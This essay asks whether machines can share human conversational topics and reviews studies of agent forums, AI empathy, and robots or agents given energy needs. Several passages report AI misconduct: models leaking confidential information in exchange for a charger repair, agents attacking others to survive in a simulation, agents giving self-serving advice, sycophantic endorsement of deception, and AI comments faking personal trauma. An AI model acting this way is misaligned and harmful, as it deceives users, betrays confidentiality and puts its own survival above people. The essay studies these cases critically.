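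Models do not always follow these rules. Ahmed and colleagues wrote test questions for each rule in three companies' published documents, and had each company's own model judge whether its answers complied. Average compliance was about 82% for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google, whose model was tested on the old Sparrow rules. The judges sometimes read the rules too literally. Under one OpenAI rule, models should prevent imminent harm but offer only generic advice, and the judges marked models down for explaining how to give CPR. The averages cover every kind of rule, so they don't measure how well models follow rules about their own interests.

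Training for curiosity and openness may have contributed to the conversations between copies of Claude. Two warm, curious models could easily end up discussing the open question of what they are. To test this, a developer could run the same conversations with versions of a model from before and after that part of its training. If only the later version turned to consciousness, the interest would have come from the developer's training. It could still be real, but it would be weak evidence of what machines find interesting by nature.

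### How much narrower are machines than people?

Neither large study of Moltbook included people for comparison. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) compared a language model, GPT-5.2, with people, using 120 Reddit threads from before ChatGPT about entertainment, gaming, technology and relationships. For each thread, the model wrote 15 comments to replace the human replies, each in response to the thread so far. In the generic version, the model's only instruction about its identity was to behave like an ordinary Reddit user. In another version, it wrote each comment as one of 68 personas, which combined an age group, a gender and a writing style with examples from real users.

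They measured how much the comments in a thread repeated each other. Software turns each comment into a vector, so that comments with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of comments *i* and *j* is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

similarity = (**e***ᵢ* · **e***ⱼ*) / (‖**e***ᵢ*‖ ‖**e***ⱼ*‖)

The cosine similarity between two comments' vectors is 1 when the vectors point the same way and about 0 when the comments have nothing in common. Fifteen comments make 105 pairs, and a higher average similarity across those pairs means a narrower discussion.

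The average was 0.541 for the generic model, 0.458 with personas and 0.225 for people, so personas closed only about a quarter of the gap. Personas also brought comment length close to the human average, so longer comments alone don't explain the rest of the gap. Giving most of the comments to female personas made technology threads turn more often to usability, caregiving and unnoticed maintenance work, but it did not make the discussions broader overall.

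People had set the subject of all these threads, so the experiment shows that the model found fewer things to say about a given subject, not that it would choose fewer subjects. One model playing 15 people is also at a disadvantage against 15 people who have had different lives. We would expect a novelist who wrote all the comments to repeat herself too.

Chakraborty and colleagues made the same measurement on 483 Moltbook threads, where agents used different models, and found an average of 0.321. They suggest that the variety of models and communities helped lower it. But a comment advertising a token under a post about memory also lowers the average, because it is unrelated to the comments around it. Moltbook has so much advertising that some of its apparent breadth probably comes from off-topic comments.

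The subjects differed more clearly. Only people discussed particular gadgets and operating systems, reactions to music and television, details of health and dating, and games in progress. Subjects unique to the agents included coordination between agents, passing on memories, server infrastructure, authorship and trust. Even under entertainment and relationships, the agents often turned to identity and meaning.

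The choice of threads exaggerates this contrast. To represent entertainment on Moltbook, the researchers used communities for humour and creative work, but also ones for philosophy and "ponderings". For relationships, they included general discussion and introductions. Reddit's entertainment threads came from communities about films, music, books and anime. If the researchers had taken them from a philosophy community, people would have seemed less interested in television. But the choice of threads does not explain why most of the topics people discussed depend on something that happened to a particular person, such as a bad date or a phone that stopped working.

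In a second experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues asked 221 students to discuss their Thanksgiving memories in nine online threads. Three threads had only people, three also had generic AI agents, and three had people and agents with personas. In the threads with agents, one agent had a chance to comment after every two human comments. When a student wrote that the family dog had eaten the holiday meal, a generic agent asked, "Did you have enough left to salvage dinner?" and the student came back to finish the story.

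In the threads without AI, 63% of the students who posted got no reply, compared with 27% in those with generic agents and 21% in those with personas. The students' own comments also became more varied. The average similarity between these comments fell from 0.40 without AI to about 0.30 with either kind of agent, as the students wrote more about games, films and other holidays. These averages come from only three threads each, so some of the difference could be due to chance. The agents kept to the subject people had set, with no sign that they steered the discussion towards consciousness or server infrastructure.

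Agents with personas used "I" or "my" in 94% of their comments and told personal stories about experiences they had never had, such as Thanksgiving dinner. Generic agents rarely wrote about themselves, and 68% of their comments contained a question. Students replied to 31% of the generic agents' comments and 24% of those from agents with personas. They also felt more heard in the threads with generic agents, with an average rating of 5.1 out of 7, compared with 4.5 in each of the other two conditions.

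## Does sharing a topic require having lived it?

When a student's dog ate the Thanksgiving meal, the agent asked whether enough was left to salvage dinner. It was talking sensibly about food it could never have eaten, but it is harder to say whether it shared the topic with the student. Philosophers often approach such questions through a remark by the Austrian-born philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein: "If a lion could talk we wouldn't be able to understand it." The remark comes from notes that his editors published in 1953, after his death, as part of *Philosophical Investigations*.

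The remark seems wrong at first, since zoologists already understand a good deal about lions. Schroeder's *God, Lions, and Englishwomen* (2018) compares the main interpretations. On one kind of reading, lions and people share no way of life. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker held that a lion's natural behaviour is too different from ours for any noise it made to count as speech, so a talking lion in a fairy tale is really a human in a lion's shape. Hanjo Glock allowed that lions might have a language of growls and roars, but thought we could never learn it because lions live so differently from us.

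Schroeder argues that Wittgenstein's lion is only unfamiliar. Shortly before the remark, Wittgenstein describes travellers in a strange country who have mastered the language and still do not understand the people. In an earlier draft, the lion is an enigma because of its behaviour. If a male lion took over a pride and killed the male cubs its predecessor had fathered, we would find it no less strange for having announced its plan beforehand. On this reading, Wittgenstein was attacking the idea that we understand others by finding out what is going on inside them.

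A machine that resembled Glock's lion could never share a topic with us, but one that resembled a traveller in a strange country might eventually do so. The choice between these readings depends partly on what Wittgenstein meant by a "form of life", his term for the shared activities and reactions that give words their sense. Boncompagni, in *Elucidating Forms of Life*, notes that the expression and its plural occur only five times in the *Investigations*, and that commentators disagree about whether there is one form of life or many. If there are many, people with different forms of life already talk to one another.

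### A computer that speaks our language

Paul Goodrich, an American lawyer, adapted the remark for the title of his essay *If a Computer Could Speak, We Could Not Understand It* (2025), which does not discuss the lion itself. He argues that machines have no minds, and that a human mind probably cannot be separated from the complexity of a human life. His best example is his niece. At eleven months, she watched him spin a ring, and about thirty seconds later she had put it on her own finger. She had a pacifier in her mouth the whole time, so language played no part in convincing him that she was conscious. He compares language models to the aliens in the film *Predator*, which imitate human voices to lure their victims.

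Goodrich's problem differs from Wittgenstein's because the lion has a life that we cannot follow, whereas the computer, if Goodrich is right, has no life at all. The comparison with *Predator* understates one ability of language models, since the aliens mostly repeat phrases they have heard, while a model can answer a question that nobody has asked before. But Goodrich is right that fluent talk about grief does not prove that the speaker has grieved.

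A language model's words came from us, whereas a talking lion's words would have grown out of a lion's life and we would have to learn them. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) draws on Wittgenstein to argue that words for experience have meaning only through their relation to what is public, especially our bodies and behaviour. Wittgenstein imagined a man who writes "S" in his diary whenever he has a certain private sensation. Nobody could check whether he had used the sign correctly, so Wittgenstein concluded that it had no meaning. If "grief" worked like "S", a child could not learn the word from her parents. Children do learn it this way, so a machine that has studied how people use the word has learned at least part of what it means.

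Some of Wittgenstein's readers go further. In *Alone Together*, Beran reports Gubelmann's 2023 argument that nothing inherent prevents machines from mastering language, because mastery consists in use. Beran also cites a caution from another philosopher, Ground, that "use" may differ from "usage". Presumably usage is the pattern of words people leave behind, and use is what they do with the words, such as asking a neighbour to sit with them after a funeral. A model learns from a record of usage. It also does some things with words, such as helping a son write a eulogy, but it has never needed company as the person asking the neighbour does.

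Schroeder distinguishes three kinds of understanding, which help to locate what might be missing. One can predict what people do, see why it is reasonable, or follow them, which means being able to imagine doing the same oneself. In a Monty Python sketch, a bed salesman puts a bag over his head whenever anyone says "mattress". His colleagues can predict this perfectly, but nobody can follow it. Similarly, a listener may recognise that a remark is a joke and still be unable to play along. Schroeder concludes that understanding people in this fullest sense requires tastes and attitudes similar to theirs.

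Suppose a widow keeps her husband's last voicemail and plays it every Sunday. A language model could predict that she might do this and explain why people do. To follow her in Schroeder's sense, it would have to be able to care about a voice. Wittgenstein described the person we cannot follow as someone unmoved by what excites us, which is close to what lacking concern means here. He did not require the other person to have the same past, and a friend who has never married can follow the widow.

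### Who answers for what a chatbot writes?

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, thinks the lion remark applies even more strongly to language models than to lions. He relies on Robert Brandom, an American philosopher who compares conversation to keeping score. Someone who makes a claim commits to defending it, and the others track what each speaker is committed and entitled to. Fenoglio argues that only the human keeps score in a conversation with a language model, and he sets out three conditions: only people determine whether an answer is correct, only people are accountable for acting on it, and the answer counts for something only if somebody takes it up.

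A doctor who tells a patient that a lump is harmless has to answer for the mistake if it turns out to be cancer, but if a chatbot gives the same assurance, a person or a company has to answer for it. Fenoglio argues that better models would not change this, because it depends on a model's position among people and not on its abilities. He adds that no evidence about a model's behaviour could show that it had entered the practice of answering for what it says, although he leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine such a position.

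This is a reasonable description of who is responsible at present, but it explains little about shared topics. Under Fenoglio's conditions, a model discussing grief is in the same position as one discussing long division, so the conditions cannot explain why grief seems harder to share. Accountability also seems unnecessary for sharing a topic. A four-year-old whose hamster has died can hardly defend her commitments in Brandom's sense, but she and her father can share the topic of the hamster. Conversely, if a law required chatbots to hold a licence that they could lose for giving bad advice, they would be accountable but no better acquainted with hunger.

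Common ground, which is what both speakers take for granted and know that the other takes for granted, comes closer to what sharing involves. If two people can see only Fred and one says "he will come", both know who "he" is. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that all conversation depends on common ground and that language models have none, because they contain patterns of words and no facts. He thinks people instinctively supply the missing half.

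Worden and Goodrich both point to chess, where chatbots have often made illegal moves, as if they had lost track of the game. But the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini reported in 2023 that one of OpenAI's language models played whole games at the level of a skilled amateur and rarely made an illegal move. A model can therefore keep track of at least some shared situations. Sharing what people take for granted before a conversation begins is harder. Someone who says "you know what it's like at three in the morning" assumes that the listener has lain awake worrying.

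### Turkle and the woman with the robot seal

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks this missing background makes some conversations with machines hollow. She has described a woman in a nursing home who had lost a child and talked about it to Paro, a robot shaped like a baby seal. The robot seemed to look into her eyes and follow what she was saying, and it comforted her. Turkle, who was studying such robots, found the scene distressing because the woman was trying to make sense of her life with a machine that had no experience of "the arc of a human life".

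Turkle made the same argument about conversational programs in a 2018 essay for *The New York Times*. A program can act out empathy in a conversation about someone's mother or child, but it has never had either. It had no childhood and does not face death, so in her view it cannot share these topics. She grants that such a machine can comfort people, but objects that the comfort depends on the machine appearing to know what loss is.

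But many human conversations are one-sided in the same way. A young doctor who has never been seriously ill talks to an old man about dying. A historian who has never gone hungry spends days interviewing a labour camp survivor, and may know more than the survivor about how the camp worked. A husband discusses childbirth with his wife, and a male obstetrician discusses it with his patients. We do not usually conclude that these people lack a shared topic. If sharing a topic required having had the same experience, even two widows might not share the topic of widowhood, because one may have loved her husband and the other feared hers.

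Turkle could reply that all these people have related experiences. The doctor has been ill and will die one day, and the husband has felt pain and may have been terrified for his wife. The examples therefore show that a person can share a topic without having had the particular experience, but not that someone could do so without any related experience.

This reply makes sharing a matter of degree, which fits how people behave. Alcoholics Anonymous began in 1935 with the idea that one drinker can talk to another in a way that a doctor cannot, and bereaved parents form groups for a similar reason. Many people in both kinds of group also talk to doctors and friends who have never had a drinking problem or lost a child. They seem to want both kinds of conversation, so talking with someone who lacks the experience is different but still worthwhile.

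Firsthand experience may also matter less than Turkle suggests. A patient might see two cancer specialists, one who had the disease herself but keeps glancing at the clock, and another who has always been healthy but phones in the evening to ask how the first night went. Many patients would feel that the second specialist shared their trouble more fully. If so, much of what a good listener contributes is concern, which does not require having had the same illness. If Boden is right that nothing matters to a being without needs, a machine would still lack concern, but not because it never had a childhood.

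### The same words under a different label

Psychologists have tested how much people's reactions to a supportive message depend on who they think wrote it. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact*, asked participants to describe a complicated situation they were dealing with. Each participant then received a reply from a person or a chatbot. The researchers labeled some chatbot replies as human and some human replies as AI.

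A chatbot's replies made people feel more heard than replies from other people did, and the chatbot was also better at detecting their emotions. Independent raters later found that the chatbot focused on emotional support, whereas human responders more often offered practical suggestions. But participants felt less heard when they believed the reply came from AI.

*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-generated Empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies, with 6,282 participants, of how labelling a reply as human or AI affects the reader. AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told participants that people had written some of them. Participants rated the supposedly human replies as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The difference persisted when the researchers changed the length of the replies, the delay before they arrived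 and the model that wrote them. Participants who suspected that a supposedly human writer had used AI gave lower ratings.

The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. This suggests that people doubt a machine's firsthand experience and concern more than its competence. "I feel for you" is worth less if the writer feels nothing, but an explanation of why someone is upset can be useful whoever wrote it.

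The experiments show that people's beliefs about the writer affect how much they value the words, but not whether those beliefs are true. The AI label would presumably have lowered the ratings even if the model had cared. A high rating also doesn't establish that anything was shared. Suppose a woman writes for a year to someone she thinks is a widower, then discovers that a language model wrote every reply. She may still value what she learned about grief, but she would probably conclude that she had been wrong to think her correspondent shared it. If she is right, sharing depends on a fact about the correspondent that she could not have established from her own feelings during the exchange.

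### What people bring to chatbots

The largest published study of what people discuss with a chatbot is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, some of whom worked for OpenAI. Software sorted about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025 by topic. Practical guidance, finding information and writing made up nearly 80% of use. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games and role play for 0.4%. People also consulted the chatbot about bodily needs, though it has no body. Health, fitness, beauty and self-care made up 5.7% of messages, and cooking 0.9%.

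Anthropic found a similarly small share in *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025). People sought emotional support, personal advice or company in 2.9% of conversations with Claude, and companionship and role play together made up less than 0.5%. Both companies studied their own products, and neither figure covers apps presented as friends or lovers. The data are from 2025 or earlier, and habits may have changed since.

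People talk to each other about quite different things than they discuss with chatbots. Robin Dunbar, a British psychologist, and two colleagues listened to conversations in public places in the 1990s and found that social matters, such as relationships and personal experiences, took up about two thirds of the time. The difference might mean that people do not see a chatbot as someone to share their lives with. But much of it could arise because people use chatbots at work and for homework, while Dunbar's group listened to people relaxing together.

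A small share can also be a large number of messages. ChatGPT users sent about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, and 1.9% of that is roughly 340 million. The number of messages also doesn't measure importance, because someone might ask about forty spreadsheets and only once about a divorce. Surveys that count people instead of messages give a different impression. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that studies children's use of technology, reported in 2025 that about a third of American teenagers had used AI companions for social interaction and relationships.

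### Claims to a past that never happened

Someone who tells a chatbot about a divorce may get the reply "I went through the same thing". The personas in the Thanksgiving experiment told similar stories, and Turing's machine could have typed that it liked strawberries and cream. Worden thinks that even milder statements by language models, such as "I feel" or "I understand", are false, because nothing happens inside the computer except digital electronics. This reasoning is flawed, because someone could use it to argue that people have no feelings either, on the grounds that nothing happens inside a brain except electrical and chemical activity.

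Claims about the past are easier to judge. If a chatbot writes that its mother died when it was nine, the claim is false whether or not the chatbot is conscious. Such claims can also do harm. In April 2025, the moderators of a Reddit community for debating opinions revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly posted more than a thousand AI-written comments there. Some were written as if by a rape survivor or a counsellor who worked with victims of abuse. Many members were angry, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

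These inventions mislead people because personal experience is evidence. When a widow hears from another widow that the second year was easier than the first, she learns that at least one person found it so. If a model invented the other widow, the first has not learned this, even if the general claim happens to be true. A model could honestly write that many bereaved people describe the second year as easier and that others find it harder. Invented grief does not mislead readers of a novel, or a user who asks a chatbot to play a character, because they know it is invented.

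A machine that is honest about not having lived an experience no longer appears to know it firsthand, but it can still discuss it competently. This honesty may even improve the conversation, since the students in the Thanksgiving experiment replied more often to the agents without personas.

### A speaker with nothing to gain

Having nothing at stake may help a machine as an adviser, because people often look for advisers who have nothing to gain from their decision. A woman deciding whether to sell her late mother's house, for example, may not want to rely on her brother's opinion if he hopes to live in it.

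Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests that language models could offer impartiality on questions of justice. He starts from the American philosopher John Rawls, who asked people to imagine choosing the principles of their society without knowing their own class, race, sex or talents. People cannot actually forget these things. A language model has no inherited wealth or family, and tax changes do not make it richer or poorer. Neuman proposes that it might approach impartiality by combining many people's points of view, which he calls a "view from everywhere". He presents this as a hypothesis and does not claim that models have already achieved it.

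He also proposes two ways to test it. Researchers could invent groups, called the Orins, Belans and Taves, and specify their income, health and opportunities. If a model's decisions changed when they gave the same groups familiar names, it would be reacting to what it had learned about those names. Researchers could also put a historically dominant group in the worst position and see whether the model protected whoever was worst off.

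Impartial advisers can still disagree. Suppose a policy would make 90 people better off by 2 units each and 10 people worse off by 10 units each. The average change is (90 × 2 − 10 × 10) / 100 = 0.8, so someone with an equal chance of being any of the 100 people would gain on average. The economist John Harsanyi reasoned this way. Rawls gave priority to the worst off, so he would have rejected the policy if those 10 people were already the poorest. Neither answer favours the person who gives it, so a machine's lack of personal interests does not determine which one it should choose.

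Present models may not be impartial. Neuman points out that affluent and literate people wrote a disproportionate share of the training text, and that companies build models for commercial purposes. Training also rewards answers that users like. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when the user had manipulated or deceived someone. Such a model has no stake in the house, but it may side with whichever sibling asks for its opinion.

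A stake can also make an adviser more careful. A mountain guide roped to a client has good reason to test the anchor, and a friend who recommends a surgeon will have to face us if the operation goes badly. A chatbot loses nothing by being wrong. It may still judge the division of an estate more fairly than anyone in the family, provided it hears both sides, but its impartiality is much less useful to a daughter who, after the funeral, wants to talk about her mother with someone else who misses her.

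## Would a machine with needs of its own find more to talk about?

The daughter who wants to talk about her mother is looking for someone who has also lost something. If concern and interest both come from what a creature must do to stay alive, engineers could perhaps give a machine both by building it with needs. They may already have done so, since every computer needs electricity.

### Is electricity a need like food?

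A computer stops without power, but people who trace interests to survival, such as Heylighen, do not think this is enough to give it interests, because it neither looks for power nor renews its own parts. It can also sit unplugged for a year and then start again, whereas an organism that stops maintaining itself dies. Running out of power harms the computer so little that it would have no reason to care what happens around it.

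A critic can answer that these are differences of degree. A wood frog can freeze until its heart stops, then revive when it thaws. A newborn baby does little to obtain food except cry, while a robot vacuum cleaner drives back to its dock when its battery runs low. In the late 1940s, the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built small wheeled robots, which he called tortoises, that avoided bright light when their batteries were full. When the batteries were nearly empty, the tortoises headed for a lamp that marked the hutch where they could recharge.

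*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) also treats this kind of autonomy as a matter of degree, depending on how much a system's own activity contributes to its continued existence. A defender of the survival view can accept this and still say that a laptop has almost no such autonomy.

It is also unclear what needs the electricity. A language model is a set of numbers that may be in use on thousands of computers at once, so a power cut in one building stops some of the computers but leaves the model intact. A robot with one body and one battery is a better candidate for a machine with needs.

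### Connoisseurs of electric current

Cynthia Breazeal, an American roboticist known for robots that interact socially with people, has suggested that machines would have desires unlike ours, for things such as repair and fuel. The writer and former programmer Ellen Ullman discusses this idea in her book *Life in Code*. According to an essay published by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, Ullman found such a robot's inner life hard to imagine, and what she could imagine did not appeal to her. She would rather be human and want human things than enthuse about machines that had become, in the essay's words, "connoisseurs of electric current".

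Ullman's reaction concerns whether such a machine would be good company and leaves open whether it would have interests. The essay's author had a more basic difficulty imagining that AlphaGo could want to play, though it was easy to imagine connecting it to a loudspeaker so that it asked passers-by for a game. The author suspected that seeing how a thing works inside makes it impossible to imagine desire in it. But a neurosurgeon who has seen inside a patient's brain does not conclude that the patient wants nothing, so this may only be a limit on the imagination, as the author allows.

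### A body that can come to harm

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, proposed that an intelligent machine should have a goal of its own, which is to preserve itself. Organisms do this through homeostasis, which keeps quantities such as temperature and energy within the range they need to survive. Man and Damasio hold that in creatures with minds, feelings express how well the body is doing. Their machines would draw on soft robotics, a field in which engineers had made electronic skin that locates damage and materials that heal themselves. Such a machine might have an equivalent of feelings and, under certain conditions, might care about what it does.

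A battery gauge alone would not give a machine needs of its own. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) defines a system as vulnerable if its internal state affects its ability to regulate that state, so that looking after itself becomes harder as its condition worsens. A starving animal grows too weak to hunt, but many robots drive roughly as well at 30% charge as at 90%. Engineers could change this, and *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) lists several ways to do so in a simulation, such as making an agent's sensors less accurate as its energy falls.

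Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, built a very simple system of this kind. They objected that earlier "homeostatic" machines only kept an arbitrary number within a range, and that this number didn't affect how the machines worked. Their own network learned to recognise handwritten digits, and the digits could alter its learning rate, which determines how much it changes after each mistake. Digits from 5 to 9 raised the rate and digits from 0 to 4 lowered it. At regular intervals, the network classified a digit, estimated whether "ingesting" it would improve accuracy on recent examples, and ingested it only if so.

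The researchers then kept swapping the labels of randomly chosen digits, so that a 9 might count as a 0. With a swap after every 100 digits, a network with a fixed learning rate fell almost to the level of guessing, while the homeostatic one kept improving. With no swaps, the fixed-rate network was slightly more accurate.

Man and colleagues describe the network as exposed to its own mistakes, but in their published procedure the learning rate changes according to the label the network gives a digit, even when that label is wrong. Mistaking a 9 for a 4 therefore harms the network less than one would expect. They also did not compare their procedure with standard methods of adjusting learning rates, so its advantage may come simply from checking which rate works better. Even for a network that really was at risk, the only fact about each digit that would matter is whether it is at least 5.

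### When charge is worth more

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, worked out how a need could determine what a creature finds rewarding. Each regulated quantity has a set point, its ideal level. The creature's drive is its distance from the set point, and reward is the amount by which the drive falls:

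reward = drive before − drive after

The value of a given amount of charge to a robot can depend on the robot's condition. As a simplified example, suppose its only need is charge, the set point is 100, and the drive at level *h* is (100 − *h*)². At level 40 the drive is 60² = 3,600. Twenty units of charge raise the level to 60 and lower the drive to 40² = 1,600, so they are worth 2,000. At level 80, the same 20 units lower the drive from 400 to 0 and are worth only 400. At level 100 they would raise the drive from 0 to 400 and be worth −400, much as another helping is unpleasant after a large meal.

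Keramati and Gutkin's full formula combines several needs so that they compete. With one choice of settings, the drive is √(*a*⁴ + *b*⁴), where *a* is how far the battery's charge is below its set point and *b* is how many degrees too hot the motors are. When the battery is full, cooling the motors from 30 degrees too hot to 10 lowers the drive from 900 to 100, a reward of 800. When the battery is 60 units short, the same cooling earns a reward of only about 109. Keramati and Gutkin remark that people do not play chess, or even look for sex, on an empty stomach.

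An unmet need can leave a creature with less to talk about. In a study at the University of Minnesota in 1944 and 1945, 36 men lived for about six months on roughly half their usual food. Many became obsessed with food, read cookbooks for pleasure and lost interest in most other things. If a machine's needs worked in a similar way, it would have more to talk about when its battery was full.

Keramati and Gutkin's theory also helps explain why talk about food is mostly about taste. They describe an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to their mouths, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to their stomachs. On their account, the brain uses taste and other sensations in the mouth to estimate how much a food or drink will reduce the drive, and this estimate rewards the animal. A robot that sensed only its battery level would have nothing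 like flavour to discuss unless it could also sense differences between one power supply and another.

A machine can also learn to meet a need without sensing it. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, trained a controller for a four-legged robot whose motors tend to overheat. During training, a reward favoured movements that would keep the hottest motors cooler, but the controller never received a temperature reading. Carrying 5 kilograms, the robot walked for 174 minutes until its battery was empty, whereas under an ordinary learned controller it overheated after 19 minutes. The new controller protects the motors without any information about heat that could draw its attention.

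### A robot that could not reach its charger

Language models already know a great deal about hunger and fear, so a need might affect them differently. For *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) let several models control a small wheeled robot with a camera at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in practical jobs. Each model's main job was to deliver butter, and it could drive the robot, take photographs, send messages and return to the charging dock. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the tasks, while people operating the same robot averaged 95%.

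The best-known result came about by accident, when the battery ran low and the dock malfunctioned while the researchers were still developing the test. Claude Sonnet 3.5 repeatedly received the same instruction to dock. Its early reports soberly recommended that someone check for obstacles. Later it produced pages of comic despair, including notes from a therapy session for "docking anxiety", a song to the tune of "Memory" from the musical *Cats*, and the computer's line "I'm afraid I can't do that, Dave" from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

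As on Moltbook, the machine wrote about its own situation in forms taken from human writing. It is less clear that its need for power had much to do with it. In the published extracts, the battery reading stays at 19% while the number of failed attempts grows. A record of one instruction failing more than 20 times already reads like a farce, and a model that continues text might also have produced a musical after repeatedly failing to clear a printer jam. The researchers could not reproduce the behaviour in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capitals and emojis after each failure, although the robot needed its battery just as much.

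Sharrock and colleagues later put models under this kind of pressure deliberately. They made a model believe its battery was low and its charger broken, then offered to fix the charger in return for confidential information on an office laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of the screen, perhaps without realising it was confidential. GPT-5 refused to share the text but revealed where the laptop was. The researchers do not report making the same requests with a full battery, so the low battery may have made no difference.

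### Agents that must find energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave models a need they had to meet by their own actions. Agents lived on a simulated 30-by-30 grid. Moving used 2 units of energy and staying still used 1, and an agent that ran out died. Reaching an energy source gave an agent 50 units. Agents could also send messages, share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The instructions included these rules but no direction to try to survive.

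In one test, two agents started with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared its energy in 83.3% of trials, while GPT-4.1 neither attacked nor shared. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, so each model probably had only six trials. Before one attack, an agent wrote to its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive."

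Telling the agent in one added sentence that it was a player in a simulation game reduced GPT-4o's attacks to 16.7%. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the original aggression may have reflected a genuine survival instinct. The result could equally support the opposite conclusion, because hunger doesn't go away when a person is told they are playing a game. They also suggest that models absorb survival habits from human writing, which fits better with the large effect of a single sentence.

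When energy was plentiful, GPT-4.1-mini agents settled near the energy sources once they had enough and could no longer reproduce, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. Both had the same need and had met it, so the need cannot explain the difference.

The agents' messages and notes were monotonous. One agent with 343 units and energy sources all around it recorded almost the same remarks about resources three steps in a row. But the grid contained little except energy and other agents, so even a very curious mind would soon have run out of subjects. The agents in *TerraLingua* (2026) also had energy and limited lifespans, and they could leave written records. After two agents took energy from each other and one called it self-defence, the other started a log to document "mutual energy theft". The need for energy had led them to talk about theft and blame, which are familiar human subjects.

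Conversation itself used up energy in a simulation by Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*. Five small language models earned energy by answering exam questions and spent it on every token they generated. The cost of a message was

*C* = 0.015 × *T* × √*S*

where *T* is the number of tokens and *S* is the size of the model. For a model of size 4, a message of 1,000 tokens cost 30 units, and an easy question earned 200. A model that ran out stayed inactive until another one donated energy to it. Under these rules, a talkative agent risks its own survival, so a need for energy could even give a machine a reason to say less.

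In one version of the simulation, Hansen and colleagues told each agent to maximise the group's total energy. Agents gave energy to restart others and sometimes shut themselves down by doing so. In the other version, the researchers told each agent to maximise its own energy, and some agents gave others self-serving advice. The agents needed energy equally in both versions, so the instructions strongly influenced whose energy they tried to protect.

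### Human topics or talk about charging?

The project by Masumori, Doi and colleagues comes closest to showing what a machine with a budget would talk about in a richer world. They ran six language-model agents with internet access for about twelve weeks, and an agent that used up its monthly budget would count as dead. The agents were built on OpenClaw, the program behind most Moltbook agents, but the researchers removed its wording against self-preservation. Early on, one agent, sami, used most of its daily budget waking every five minutes and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, sami rewrote its identity file as a letter to "the next self who wakes up".

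Software grouped sami's memories into 28 themes, including its boundaries, its ability to modify itself and its failed attempts to make money. Money is a common human topic, and the budget gave sami a practical reason to think about it. The other themes resemble what agents on Moltbook wrote about without a budget that could kill them. The researchers ran no matching agents without a budget, so nobody can say how much this need added to the range of topics. The agents could also find out that they were part of an experiment in artificial life, which may have encouraged them to write about survival.

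People might find a robot's talk of charge and repair familiar. Owners of electric cars discuss charging points, and a robot with overheating joints would have something in common with a runner who has bad knees. Most needs raise similar practical questions, such as how long a supply will last and who will help if it runs out. Even without needs, a robot could discuss these questions competently by drawing on what people have written. A need would give it an outcome to care about and, if it has experiences, perhaps something like first-hand knowledge of running short.

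The range of its interests would also depend on how far ahead it had to plan. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* describes an agent whose needs lead it to keep as many future options open as possible. Such an agent would have reason to learn about much more than the nearest charger. But like an agent with Omohundro's drives, it might drop a subject as soon as the subject stopped being useful.

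Engineers could also choose needs that are closer to ours. Breazeal's robot Kismet, developed in the late 1990s, had drives for contact with people, stimulation and rest. When it had gone without company for too long, it tried to attract someone's attention. A language model with a drive for contact would have a reason to start conversations and find out what people enjoy talking about. It would also have a reason to keep them talking even when they need sleep, and it would no longer be an adviser with nothing to gain.

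Man and colleagues repeat a suggestion from 2019 that machines with feelings of self-interest should also be able to understand such feelings in others. A designer could build this in by making another's need count towards the machine's own drive. In the earlier example, suppose a robot at level 80 meets another at level 40, and its drive is its own squared shortfall plus *w* times the other's. Giving away 20 units raises the first part by 1,200, from 400 to 1,600, and lowers the other robot's squared shortfall by 2,000, so the gift reduces the total drive if *w* is more than 0.6. A fully charged robot would make the same gift at any *w* above 0.2. The robot could not give charge to a person who had not eaten all day, but it would have a reason to ask whether she had any food in the house.
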